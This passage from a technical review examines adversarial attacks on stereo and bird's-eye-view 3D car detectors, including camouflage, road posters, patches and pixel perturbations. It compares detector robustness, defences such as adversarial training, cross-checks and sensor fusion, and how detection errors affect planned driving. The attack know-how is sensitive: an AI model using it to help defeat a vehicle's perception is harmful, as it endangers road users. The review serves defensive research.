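| BEVDet, trained with rebalanced classes | 35.0% | 42.1% |

BEVDet belongs to a different family of detectors, so this is better evidence of transfer than the simulation. But the number of independent observations is unclear. The exact figure for CNCA in the last row is 34.99%, which no whole number of cars out of 150 or fewer can produce, so the rates must count something other than one car per sample.

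The trial also lacked a control with an unusual but non-adversarial pattern, so some of the lost detections may be due to the car's unusual appearance alone. A detection counted as lost if its IoU with the true box fell below 0.5. A shift of about 1.6 m along the length of a 4.9 m car is enough to cause this, so the detector may have found some of the "lost" cars but put them in the wrong position.

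### Which errors the four studies measured

| Study | Main test | Real trial | Missed cars | Invented cars | Position | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended car texture | CARLA, five stereo networks | 1:30 model, 300 stereo pairs | no | no | depth of pixels, no boxes | no |
| Road posters | nuScenes images, six detectors | one poster, 1,378 cases | no | yes | only as a limit for success | no |
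| Object beside a car | nuScenes images, three detectors | example images only | yes, mixed with position errors | only through AP | partly, through AP at four distances | only inside NDS |
| Vehicle camouflage | CARLA, five detectors | full-size car, 150 samples per finish | yes, mixed with position errors | no | no | no |

None of the four studies reports heading errors separately. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out heading because a ghost near the poster is dangerous whichever way it points. A ghost has no true heading to compare with, but one that appears to cross the lane may provoke a different reaction from one that appears to drive ahead. The twelve headings in Zhao and colleagues' tests were the directions the painted car actually faced, not the detector's estimates.

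The *SABER* results don't separate heading errors from other box errors. Subtracting the AP part from the nuScenes detection score (NDS) leaves the sum of five error-based scores, where higher is better. For BEVDet, this sum fell from 2.31 with the plain cylinders to 1.87 with the patterned ones, out of a possible 5. The drop may come from worse position, size, speed or heading in the remaining boxes, or from the rule that sets an error to 1 when the detector finds too few objects.

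The camouflage trial would be the easiest to extend to heading errors. The car was real and stationary, so its true heading could be measured once for each set of images and compared with the heading of every box the detectors still produced. Printed camouflage covers the doors and bonnet but has to leave the lights, windows and tyres largely uncovered, and in Mousavian and colleagues' experiment, covering the tyres, lights and mirrors changed the estimated heading most. Camouflage might therefore make detectors miss a car more easily than it makes them reverse the car's heading.

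## Choosing and training a detector that is harder to fool

Most of the detectors in these experiments were trained only on clean images, so any resistance they showed came from their design. Two large comparisons measure how much design matters. Both test single-camera and multi-camera detectors on nuScenes, so their results apply to stereo detectors only by analogy.

### Which designs resist better

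Xie and colleagues attacked 17 versions of seven detectors on nuScenes-mini, a small subset of nuScenes. They used PGD with ε = 5 to run two attacks, one on class labels and one on localisation. On clean images, the detectors had nuScenes detection scores (NDS) between 0.26 and 0.52. Only one version had an average NDS above 0.2 under the white-box attacks.

Xie and colleagues conclude that attacks on the class label do more damage than attacks on the box. This holds for all 17 versions when the attack uses patches. Under whole-image perturbations, the label attack left a lower mAP than the localisation attack for 13 versions, but a lower NDS for only eight. mAP is probably more sensitive to the label attack because a car labelled as a pedestrian can't match at any distance, while a car displaced by 1.5 m still matches at the 2 m and 4 m limits.

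The next table compares four detectors that use the same image network, ResNet101, and have similar clean scores. The attacks change the whole image.

| Detector | Type | Clean NDS | Label attack, NDS | Label attack, mAP | Localisation attack, NDS | Localisation attack, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | one camera | 0.395 | 0.154 | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.052 |
| PGD-Det | one camera | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.111 | 0.069 |
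| BEVDet | BEV | 0.386 | 0.112 | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| BEVDepth | BEV | 0.417 | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.169 | 0.146 |

Under the localisation attack, BEVDepth's NDS was 53% higher than PGD-Det's. A plausible reason is that a BEV detector finds each object at a cell of its ground map and then corrects the position slightly, so an attacker has to make a different cell score highest to move a box by several metres. A single-camera detector estimates the distance directly as a number, which can drift more freely. Under the label attack, however, both single-camera detectors did better than both BEV detectors.

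Better depth estimates also helped. BEVDet and BEVDepth differ only in their depth module, which BEVDepth trains on laser measurements. BEVDepth's NDS was about 8% higher on clean images, and under attack its lead grew to 40% with a smaller image network, ResNet50, and 21% with ResNet101. DSGN also learns depth from laser measurements, so it may benefit too. But the most robust single-frame detector was DETR3D, which estimates no depth map. Its average NDS under attack was 0.176, or 0.195 when it was trained with rare object classes shown more often.

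AutoPGD, the attack with an adaptive step size, gave a different ranking. The position and orientation errors in the table are averages over the object classes.

| Detector | NDS | mAP | Position error (m) | Orientation error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Det | 0.170 | 0.054 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| FCOS3D | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DETR3D | 0.137 | 0.052 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| PETR | 0.088 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
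| BEVDet | 0.077 | 0.020 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

DETR3D fell from first place to third, behind the two single-camera detectors, so a team that chose its detector using results from only one attack could choose wrongly. The errors are weak evidence about displaced cars, because many of them are probably nuScenes' substitute value of 1.

### Does a bird's-eye-view map help or hurt?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, conclude that BEV detectors are more vulnerable to attack than others. They attacked detectors on the nuScenes validation set using FGSM and ten-step PGD, maximising the whole training loss with budgets from 0.1 to 8. The table gives their results, in percent, for the five camera-only detectors under PGD at ε = 1.

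| Detector | BEV map | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Attacked NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 29.8 | 9.3 | 19.1 |
| BEVDet | yes | 29.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| BEVDepth | yes | 33.2 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| DETR3D | no | 34.7 | 1.8 | 15.9 |
| BEVFormer | yes | 37.0 | 1.6 | 11.7 |

Zhu and colleagues' text gives BEVFormer's mAP under PGD at this budget as 6.3, but in their own data that is the FGSM value.

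DETR3D and BEVFormer use the same image network, and the attack changed the image features of both by almost the same amount, so their difference in robustness had to arise later. On BEVFormer's ground map, the perturbation produced strong responses in empty places, and these became numerous invented objects. A map of the whole surroundings consists mostly of empty cells, and each is another place where an attack could produce an invented object. This is consistent with the invented objects that Zhang and colleagues saw beside the road when they attacked DSGN, which also builds such a map.

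The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The training loss that Zhu and colleagues attacked includes the classification loss, and in Xie and colleagues' results BEV detectors also did worse when the attack targeted labels. DETR3D, the most robust design in Xie and colleagues' study, counts as a BEV detector there but not in Zhu and colleagues' study. A ground map probably makes it harder for an attack to shift a detected car's position and easier to make the detector invent a car. A stereo team that chooses a design with a ground map should therefore test for invented cars first.

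Image resolution has a smaller effect. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet and BEVDepth on images about twice as wide and twice as tall, the detectors' NDS at ε = 1 rose to 10.8 and 11.0, still well below FCOS3D's 19.1.

### Memory of earlier frames

Some detectors combine the current images with features from earlier frames. When Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame, adding one clean earlier frame raised BEVDepth's NDS from 0.149 to 0.214 (44%) and BEVDet's from 0.107 to 0.159 (49%). Some of this gain comes from better velocity estimates, which count towards NDS. mAP rose less, by 31% for BEVDepth and 21% for BEVDet.

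When Xie and colleagues attacked every frame, BEVFormer-Base did worse with its memory than without it, but BEVFormer-Small did better, scoring 0.159 with memory and 0.132 without. The second comparison is uneven because the small version without memory was already poor on clean images. They say that errors accumulate in the memory, and they measured how far the ground map's features had moved from their clean values. This error was 0.11 in the first attacked frame, 0.27 in the third and 0.22 in the eleventh, so it rose quickly and then levelled off. When they attacked only the eleventh frame, the error was 0.16.

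Those attacks computed a new perturbation for each frame, but a printed pattern can't change between frames. Memory helped more clearly against fixed patterns. Zhu and colleagues attached one patch to the surface of each object in a scene and used the same patch throughout the sequence. With patches 5% of the object's size, BEVFormer had an NDS of 35.0 with memory and 30.3 without, and BEVDet had 17.5 with memory and 12.7 without. Stereo R-CNN and DSGN use a single pair of images, so they lack this protection unless a tracker provides it.

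### Adversarial training

A team can also train a detector on attacked images. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ_L, δ_R of L(I_L + δ_L, I_R + δ_R; θ) ],

where neither perturbation may exceed ε and the average runs over the training images. In each training step, the program first runs an attack such as PGD on a batch of images to approximate the inner maximum. It then holds the perturbations fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

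The method slows training and lowers accuracy on clean images. Ten PGD steps need ten extra forward and backward passes for every training image. At DSGN's speed of about 0.7 seconds per pair, the extra forward passes alone would take about seven hours for each epoch on KITTI's 3,712 training pairs. Accuracy on clean images falls because the network learns to ignore faint details that are useful when nobody has tampered with them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in the 2022 journal version of their work.

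Adversarial training protects a detector only against the kind of perturbation used in training. If the training attack is weak, the detector learns to resist only weak attacks. Training with a one-step attack is especially risky because the network can learn to make that single step fail while remaining vulnerable to attacks that take several steps.

### SmoothStereo, step by step

Ordinary adversarial training treats a stereo pair like any other input. Sun and colleagues' method, SmoothStereo, adds an extra term, or regulariser, to the loss of Stereo R-CNN to make use of the fact that both cameras see the same scene.

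Let f_L(I_L) and f_R(I_R) be what the network computes separately from the left and right images, for instance the positions of a car's two rectangles. The distance between them is

D = ‖f_L(I_L) − f_R(I_R) + m‖,

where m is a constant margin that Sun and colleagues added so that training would not push the two outputs to become identical. Write I_L′ and I_R′ for the attacked images and D′ for the distance computed from them. The distance depends on where the car is, so an attack should not alter it. The regulariser is therefore the size of the change:

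L_b = |D′ − D|.

This expression is awkward to optimise, so Sun and colleagues replace it with something that is never smaller. The difference between the lengths of two vectors is at most the length of their difference. Applied to D′ and D, this rule removes m, which appears in both:

L_b ≤ ‖[f_L(I_L′) − f_L(I_L)] − [f_R(I_R′) − f_R(I_R)]‖.

The length of a difference is in turn at most the sum of the two lengths:

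L_b ≤ ‖f_L(I_L′) − f_L(I_L)‖ + ‖f_R(I_R′) − f_R(I_R)‖.

What remains is how much the attack changes each side's output. Sun and colleagues split each change into a straight-line part, which the gradient predicts, and a remainder h:

‖f_L(I_L′) − f_L(I_L)‖ ≤ ‖δ_L ∇f_L‖ + h_L, with h_L = ‖f_L(I_L′) − f_L(I_L) − δ_L ∇f_L‖.

The remainder is zero if the output changes in a straight line with the pixels, so a small h_L means a smooth network. The right image gets the same treatment. So do outputs that depend on both images, such as the viewpoint angle. They need no distance between left and right, because they should simply stay the same under attack. (One formula in the conference paper prints f_R where f_L belongs. The appendix has it right.)

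Adding up all the straight-line parts as L_∇ and all the remainders as L_h gives the training problem

min over θ of [ L_o + L_∇ + max over δ_L, δ_R of L_h ],

where L_o is the detector's ordinary loss. The inner attack looks for the perturbation that makes the network behave least smoothly, and training then lowers all three terms.

The derivation loses most of the stereo idea. If an attack shifts both rectangles of a car at 20 m three pixels to the right, the distance between them stays the same, so L_b is 0, but the final bound is 3 + 3 = 6. If the attack shifts only the right rectangle by three pixels, L_b and the bound are both 3. Training on the bound therefore penalises the first attack twice as heavily, although that attack barely moves the car and the second can change its estimated depth by metres. A term that kept the difference between the two shifts would penalise depth errors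 directly.

The final problem also doesn't strictly bound the worst case, because it evaluates L_∇ at the perturbation that maximises L_h, and another perturbation could make L_∇ larger.

### What SmoothStereo gained

Sun and colleagues compared SmoothStereo with plain adversarial training, testing each detector on the same type and size of attack it had trained on. The table gives the scores under attack for cars of moderate difficulty. The AP3D values are labelled as in the paper, but those labels may be wrong for the scores under attack.

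| Attack | AP2D, plain | AP2D, SmoothStereo | AP3D, plain | AP3D, SmoothStereo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.7 | 81.54 | 82.74 | 30.62 | 31.01 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 70.82 | 72.64 | 30.57 | 31.63 |
| PGD, ε = 0.7 | 61.82 | 61.58 | 20.08 | 20.90 |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 49.11 | 49.38 | 10.38 | 12.42 |

SmoothStereo was better in 40 of 48 comparisons across all four scores and three difficulty levels, and worse in eight, with an average gain of 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues report one value for each setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown and could be as large as many of these gains.

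Adversarial training of either kind recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Under PGD at ε = 2, AP2D for moderate-difficulty cars was 43 without a defence and 49 with either kind of training, compared with 91 on clean images. Against the weakest attack, the reported AP3D was higher without a defence, at 32.94, than after either kind of training.

All three impossible scores in which AOS exceeds AP2D belong to SmoothStereo, so its heading results in particular can't be trusted until someone repeats them. The text of the journal version doesn't mention the problem.

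The conference paper also doesn't report how the retrained detectors do on clean images, and it tests no adaptive attack.

In the journal version, Sun and colleagues add a second change, which they call SmoothStereoV2. Most networks use the ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero and so has a sudden bend. They replaced it with smooth functions such as SoftPlus,

f(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)),

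which approaches ReLU as β grows. They report better results for Stereo R-CNN in most cases, and almost no extra running time.

They also tested the matching network AANet with 40 attack steps. At ε = 10.2, the perturbation that maximises L_h raised the mean disparity error of the undefended network to 88.55, 10% above what PGD achieved. Training on strong perturbations was much more effective. The error under attack usually stayed above 20 after training at ε = 0.7, but was mostly below 15 after training at ε = 10.2. The absolute values need care, because the error on clean images was already 11.17. Wang and colleagues measured 0.42 pixels for AANet on clean KITTI images, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way.

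### Training on patterns and objects

Several groups have trained bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors against physical attacks. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on images of their camouflaged car, taken with different camera settings from those used for the test images. Fine-tuning raised BEVFormer-base's score on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its score on a normal car. The score of CVT, a network that marks vehicles on a map, rose from 0.307 to 0.567, compared with 0.609 before the attack.

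This recovery is nearly complete, but it was probably easy to achieve, because a detector that has seen one camouflage can learn to recognise that pattern as a car. The important test would be to optimise a new camouflage against the fine-tuned detector.

*Adv3D* (2023) renders adversarial cars into driving scenes and tests adversarial training against a different adversarial example from the one the detector was trained on. The results suggest that such training need not reduce clean accuracy, since both clean scores rose slightly, from 0.304 to 0.311 and from 0.248 to 0.255. The scores may have risen because the added cars work as extra training data.

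Training a detector on images with faint adversarial noise seems to give it little protection against adversarial objects. In the *SABER* study, Li and colleagues replaced 10% of BEVDet's training data with images attacked by 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. They report that their patterned cylinder still fooled it, even though they had designed the cylinder against the original BEVDet. A cylinder optimised against the hardened version would presumably do at least as well. This was a mild form of adversarial training, so more of it might still help.

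A stereo team that expects both kinds of attack should therefore train on both, with the patches at the correct disparity.

### Checking the left image against the right

Software can also check each box after detection, without changing the network. With two cameras, it can use a reported car's depth to find the corresponding patch in the other image and compare the colours. This is the same comparison as in Stereo R-CNN's depth search, but the software rejects the box if the colours differ by more than a set limit.

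This check is hard to pass with a faint perturbation. With ε = 2 in each image, the attacker can change the difference between two colour values by at most 4. On a textured surface, pixels that don't belong together often differ by tens of levels, so a car reported at the wrong depth would still show a large colour difference. An attacker who knows about the check can add the colour difference to the objective, but ε still limits how much they can reduce it. The check is weakest on plain paintwork, where many depths match almost equally well, and on glass and reflections, where even the correct depth can match badly. A strict limit would therefore reject real cars, and the tester has to count how many it rejects on clean images.

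A patch or poster easily passes the check, because an invented car reported at the depth of a real surface looks consistent. The check also cannot catch a missed car, because there is no box to examine. To find missed cars, the software has to search for surfaces above the road that lie outside every detected box.

A second comparison uses the size of the car. If an attack moves the box of a car 1.5 m high from 20 m to 22 m without changing its rectangle in the image, the car would have to be 1.65 m high to fill that rectangle, which is normal. At 30 m it would have to be 2.25 m high, and the software could reject the box. The size check therefore catches only errors much larger than those that fail KITTI's overlap test.

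### Checking over time

Cars don't appear from nowhere or jump, so a tracker can discard a measurement that changes too quickly. For example, a 3 m change in a car's distance between two frames a tenth of a second apart would mean a speed of 108 km/h relative to the camera. An attacker who knows this can shift the car's measured position by 20 cm per frame instead. After one second the error is 2 m, but the false movement looks like a speed difference of only 7 km/h.

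To guard against ghosts, the software can require a new car to appear in several consecutive frames. The printed road poster of Wang and colleagues succeeded in 36% of cases. Three successes in a row would occur about 5% of the time if they were independent, but the real figure is higher because consecutive frames show the poster in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. The rule also delays the detection of every real car. At ten frames per second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m.

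*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a system that chooses its observations. It interacts with the scene over several steps and combines what it sees, so a patch has to work from several viewpoints to fool it. Much of this benefit may be lost in traffic, because a car is limited to the viewpoints along its route, while a robot can walk around an object to look again.

### Adding a laser or radar

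A laser scanner measures distance without matching images, so it is an obvious check on the cameras. Many detectors merge its points with the camera features inside one network. Zhu and colleagues attacked only the images of two such detectors. The table gives mAP in percent, with the camera-only BEVFormer for comparison. The patches are 10% of the object's size.

| Detector | Clean | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 8 | A patch for each object | One patch per class |
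|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 30.7 | 7.5 | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Combining camera images with laser data made the detectors much more accurate on clean images and much harder to fool. Yet at ε = 8, BEVFusion lost 89% of its mAP although its laser data were perfect, so a fused network doesn't automatically fall back on the intact sensor. How much damage an attack on the images can do depends on how early they enter the network. TransFusion uses only laser points when it first proposes objects, while BEVFusion mixes in the image features before that stage.

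When the attack changed only the laser points, the order reversed and BEVFusion held up better than TransFusion. When it changed both inputs, BEVFusion tended to be more vulnerable. An attacker may well reach both sensors. Xie and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Cao and colleagues (2021) on all the inputs of a fusion system at once. *AdvMTO* (2026) presents adversarial objects that work across sensor types and over time against BEV detectors, and cites an attack that misaligns the sensors in time.

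Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that current laser detectors are also fragile under coordinated changes to the laser points, even for nearby objects. Detectors trained on Waymo, a dataset with denser laser scans, were highly sensitive to these changes too. The researchers recommend adding attacked scans to the training data.

*Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, lists defences for object detection that include a network that weighs camera against laser data with learned gates, and SentiNet, which looks for suspicious regions in the image. Several others remove haze or restore visibility. These may help in fog, but an attacker's perturbation isn't haze, so a team should not count them as protection until it has tested them against attacks.

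Instead of fusing sensors inside a network, a system can run separate detectors and compare their boxes. The rule for combining them determines which errors remain. Suppose the stereo detector finds 80% of cars and the laser detector 95%, and their misses are independent. If the software accepts a car that either detector reports, it finds 99% of cars but also accepts the false cars from both. If it requires both, an attacker has to deceive two sensors to create a false car, but the software finds only 76% of cars even without an attack. If it raises an alarm at every disagreement, it does so for 23% of cars on clean data. The 99% figure is optimistic because both detectors tend to miss the same distant and half-hidden cars.

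Radar measures distance and relative speed, and paint or a printed poster hardly changes its echo, so it could expose a car that the detector invented from a flat image or placed at the wrong depth. However, radar has coarse angular resolution and separates stationary cars poorly from other stationary objects. It therefore helps least with parked cars, which can't be identified by their movement either.

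### Certified guarantees

All the evidence so far comes from attacks that people tried, and a better attack could overturn it. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the output. The most scalable method is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. As Yan and Yin explain for classifiers, this answer can't change as long as the perturbation's length is below

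R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length here is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

This guarantee is small for a stereo pair. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, heavy noise of σ = 0.25, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, R is 0.58. A perturbation that changes all of DSGN's 2.9 million input values by 4 levels out of 255 has a length of about 27, or about 46 times R. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 also exceeds R, so the guarantee is useless against a patch.

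*Detection as Regression* (2020) takes the median of a detector's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, because box coordinates are continuous numbers and have no most common value. If the attacker's perturbation is no longer than R, the median must stay between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the clean input, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For R = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If those percentiles of a car's estimated depth are 19 m and 21.5 m, no perturbation of length σ or less can move the median depth outside that range. This gives testers a bound on the position error, although the software must first decide which boxes in the noisy runs belong to the same car.

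Smoothing with a thousand noisy copies would take DSGN about 11 minutes per stereo pair and StereoDETR about 18 seconds. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) says smoothing can handle classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but also cites several negative results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

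*COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor systems against semantic attacks, which change the scene, for instance by turning an object, instead of adding noise to pixels. Such changes are closer to what can happen on a road. A similar guarantee for stereo detectors would have to cover a patch on a car's surface, seen by both cameras at the correct disparity, from every distance at which the driving software relies on the detector's box.

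## From detection errors to driving safety

A self-driving vehicle plans its path around the boxes its detector reports, so the harm from a wrong box depends on where the vehicle is going. AP does not account for this. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked Stereo R-CNN and DSGN and measured the effect on planned driving as well as on AP.

### From boxes to a planned path

The experiment used 600 scenes from KITTI's detection set. In each scene, the detector processed clean or attacked images, and a planner then searched for a path to a goal 15 m away, in the vehicle's own lane or an adjacent one. The planner used A*, a standard search method, to join short predefined manoeuvres into a path.

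A planner needs to know how other vehicles move, but a box from a single image pair doesn't contain that information. The team trained one network to decide from neighbouring frames whether an object was moving (98.31% correct on validation scenes) and another to classify the road as a street or a highway (94.64%). They then gave every moving vehicle, including the camera car, a random speed of 22 to 29 km/h on streets or 40 to 47 km/h on highways.

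The success rate is the share of scenes in which the planner finds any path. The collision rate is the share of those paths on which the vehicle hits something. Together they give the safe driving rate:

safe driving rate = success rate × (1 − collision rate).

With Stereo R-CNN and no attack, the planner found a path in its own lane in 96.4% of scenes, and 1.1% of these paths led to a collision, so the safe driving rate was 95.3%. With the true boxes, the rate was 98.0% for keeping the lane, 89.7% for moving left and 85.2% for moving right. These rates are the upper limit for any detector in this test.

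### What the attacks did to the paths

One PGD step of size 0.4 cut DSGN's AP3D for easy cars from 70.94 to 21.99, but the safe driving rate hardly changed. It went from 95.8% to 96.0% for keeping the lane, stayed at 87.7% for moving left, and fell from 83.0% to 82.2% for moving right. After three steps, DSGN's AP was close to zero, but none of the three rates had fallen by more than 1.5 points.

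When a patch lay in the part of the image that the vehicle was heading for, Stereo R-CNN's AP3D for easy cars fell only from 56.47 to 47.82 in the lane-keeping test, but the safe driving rate fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss of precision under attack and the loss of driving safety are decoupled.

Counting only collisions gives a different ranking. The next table divides all planned manoeuvres into three outcomes and averages them over the three directions. The collision and no-path columns follow from the published rates. "Perturbation" is the strongest whole-image attack, with four steps of size 1, and "patch" is the patch placed where the vehicle was heading.

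| Detector | Input | Safe path | Path with a collision | No path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo R-CNN | clean | 88.1% | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Stereo R-CNN | perturbation | 79.9% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN | patch | 69.3% | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| DSGN | clean | 88.8% | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| DSGN | perturbation | 87.2% | 3.1% | 9.6% |
| DSGN | patch | 88.8% | 1.7% | 9.5% |

The patch reduced safe driving mainly by leaving the planner without a path. In the lane-keeping test the success rate fell from 96.4% to 57.5%, which accounts for 38.9 of the 40.6 points lost in the safe driving rate, while the collision rate rose only from 1.1% to 4.7%. The perturbation more than tripled the collision rate for right lane changes, from 3.3% to 11.3% with Stereo R-CNN and from 1.7% to 5.9% with DSGN. Such an attack is hard to call harmless to driving, even if it lowers the safe driving rate by only a few points.

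Whether a missing path is dangerous depends on what the vehicle does next, and the test ends before that. Slowing down gently on an empty street is safe, but braking hard in dense traffic may not be. Adding missing paths and collisions together treats them as equally bad.

The patch figures are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues placed some patches at random and grouped them by whether they lay where the vehicle was heading. The planner found a path in 76.2% of cases when they did and 91.6% when they did not. But the published success rates for all random patches average 73.4%, which is lower than both and so impossible if the two groups make up the whole. For lane changes, random patches also did more harm than aimed ones, which were supposed to be stronger. The patch clearly disrupted planning for Stereo R-CNN, but finding out exactly how much would require rerunning the experiment.

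### Ghosts beside the road and in the lane

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the ghosts appeared. Almost all of the ghosts caused by the perturbation were beside the road, where the car would not have driven anyway, while some of the few caused by the patch blocked its way.

To find out why the perturbation's ghosts appeared at the roadside, they replaced the roadside texture with that of the road surface, and the ghosts disappeared for both detectors. They infer that a faint perturbation can turn a varied background such as a hedge into a car more easily than plain asphalt. The evidence is one example image for each detector. It is also unclear whether they computed a new perturbation after changing the texture. If they didn't, the replacement may have erased the part of the perturbation that caused the ghosts.

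Even if the claim about texture is right, the attack maximised the whole training loss and did not specifically target errors in the lane. The safe driving rate under this attack is therefore a poor guide to what a perturbation of the same size could do if it were optimised to make the detector invent a car in the lane.

Small shifts of the real boxes may explain another part of the result, because they lower AP3D but a planner that leaves a margin around each car can still steer past it. The route is also only 15 m long, which takes about two seconds to drive on a street, so in many scenes the vehicle may not hit another car even if the detector misses them all. Running the planner with an empty list of boxes would test this. If the collision rate stayed low, it would be a poor measure of the effect of missed cars on this route.

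DSGN withstood both attacks better than Stereo R-CNN in the driving test. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to spatial pyramid pooling, a module in DSGN that averages features over regions of several sizes and merges the results with the more detailed features. They trained one patch against both detectors, pasted it onto an image of random noise and compared the features layer by layer with those of the noise alone. The area where the patch changed the features spread in Stereo R-CNN until it covered almost the whole central region they examined, whereas in DSGN it grew slightly and shrank back after the pooling module.

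This is suggestive, but the two detectors differ in many other ways, and the team didn't test DSGN without the module. PSMNet also uses pyramid pooling, as *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* notes, and it was the most vulnerable of three disparity networks to whole-image perturbations. Under a randomly placed patch, DSGN also lost more AP3D on easy cars (7.1 points) than Stereo R-CNN (3.3 points). DSGN's advantage was that the planner could still find a path, and the feature maps don't explain why.

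### One frame and no brakes

In the test, the vehicle plans only once, from a single image pair. In traffic, a tracker would discard many ghosts that appear in only one frame, so the test probably exaggerates the effect of brief ghosts. It can also understate other errors. If the detector misses a car for a second, the vehicle brakes late, but a test with only one planning step can't measure that delay.

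The random speeds add another uncertainty. The planner may treat a car that was nearly stationary in the real scene as moving away at 25 km/h, or the reverse, and this changes which paths lead to a collision.

In a closed-loop test, a simulator renders the scene, the driving software detects, plans, steers and brakes, and the simulator renders the next frame from the vehicle's new position. An open-loop test replays recorded driving, so the vehicle's decisions don't change the following images. *KG-ASG* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic, warns against comparing closed-loop and open-loop results directly. Attacks usually succeed less often in closed-loop tests, because the vehicle can brake or steer away.

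Open-loop results can rank systems wrongly. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports on two driving networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, that received extra training on dangerous traffic scenes. One set of training scenes gave DiffusionDrive its best collision rate on Challenger, an open-loop test. After the same training, its collision rate in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test, was 38.8%, compared with 37.5% before. SparseDrive's rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 28.0% to 19.1%. The training scenes contained dangerous traffic and no altered images, but the same caution applies to tests with perturbations.

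The closest test with stereo images is in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, where Apollo hit the painted car in most of the simulated runs. In the example runs, Apollo slowed and changed lane 10 m before a car with normal paint. When the car had the adversarial texture, Apollo kept its speed and lane and drove into the back of it. The paper doesn't report the number of runs and uses scenes chosen as representative, so its collision rates don't estimate how often a vehicle would crash on an ordinary route.

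*ControlLoc* (2024) used Apollo in a different simulator to study an attack on the tracked position of a car seen by a camera. It first measured in physical tests where the tracker placed the car during the attack, then fed those positions into the driving system. Shifting a car's tracked position into the vehicle's path caused an emergency stop or a collision in 91.3% of runs, and shifting it out of the path did so in 71.3%. There were no emergency stops or collisions without an attack. This setup tests how the driving system reacts to a wrong position, but not whether the attack would fool the detector on the simulator's images.

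*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) comes closer to testing the complete loop from detection to driving, though it concerns vehicles that share laser data rather than cameras. In CARLA, the attacked vehicle detected, planned and drove in every frame. When the attacker made a neighbouring car appear to be in the vehicle's lane, the vehicle braked on a clear road. When the attacker made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it, the vehicle braked late in four of ten cases, and the time to collision dropped from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the vehicle was still driving at 22 km/h when the time to collision was 0.1 seconds.

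Different kinds of driving failure can also get the same closed-loop score. *AD²* (2026) evaluates attacks on the cameras of driving agents with the CARLA leaderboard's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. An agent that finishes its route but hits one car scores 60, and so does one that stops safely after 60% of the route. Testers who compare missed and invented cars therefore need to report collisions and unfinished routes separately.

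None of these experiments both applies an image attack to a stereo 3D detector and recomputes the detector's boxes as the vehicle reacts. Such an experiment could use Stereo R-CNN, whose code is public, and CARLA, which can simulate two cameras.

### What each error costs, by place and distance

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes rating an error by the effort the vehicle needs to avoid a collision. An invented car close ahead causes unnecessary braking, while a missed car means the vehicle must brake harder once it detects the car.

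The braking needed for a stationary car follows from the vehicle's speed v, the distance D at which the software first accepts the box, and the delay t before the brakes work:

a = v² / (2(D − vt)).

The table uses a delay of 0.5 seconds. Full braking on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s².

| Distance at which the box appears | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.0 m/s² | impossible | impossible |
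| 15 m | 3.2 m/s² | impossible | impossible |
| 20 m | 2.2 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² | impossible |
| 30 m | 1.3 m/s² | 4.2 m/s² | impossible |
| 40 m | 1.0 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 8.5 m/s² |

DSGN's range ends at 40.4 m, so at 80 km/h it would detect a stationary car too late even without an attack.

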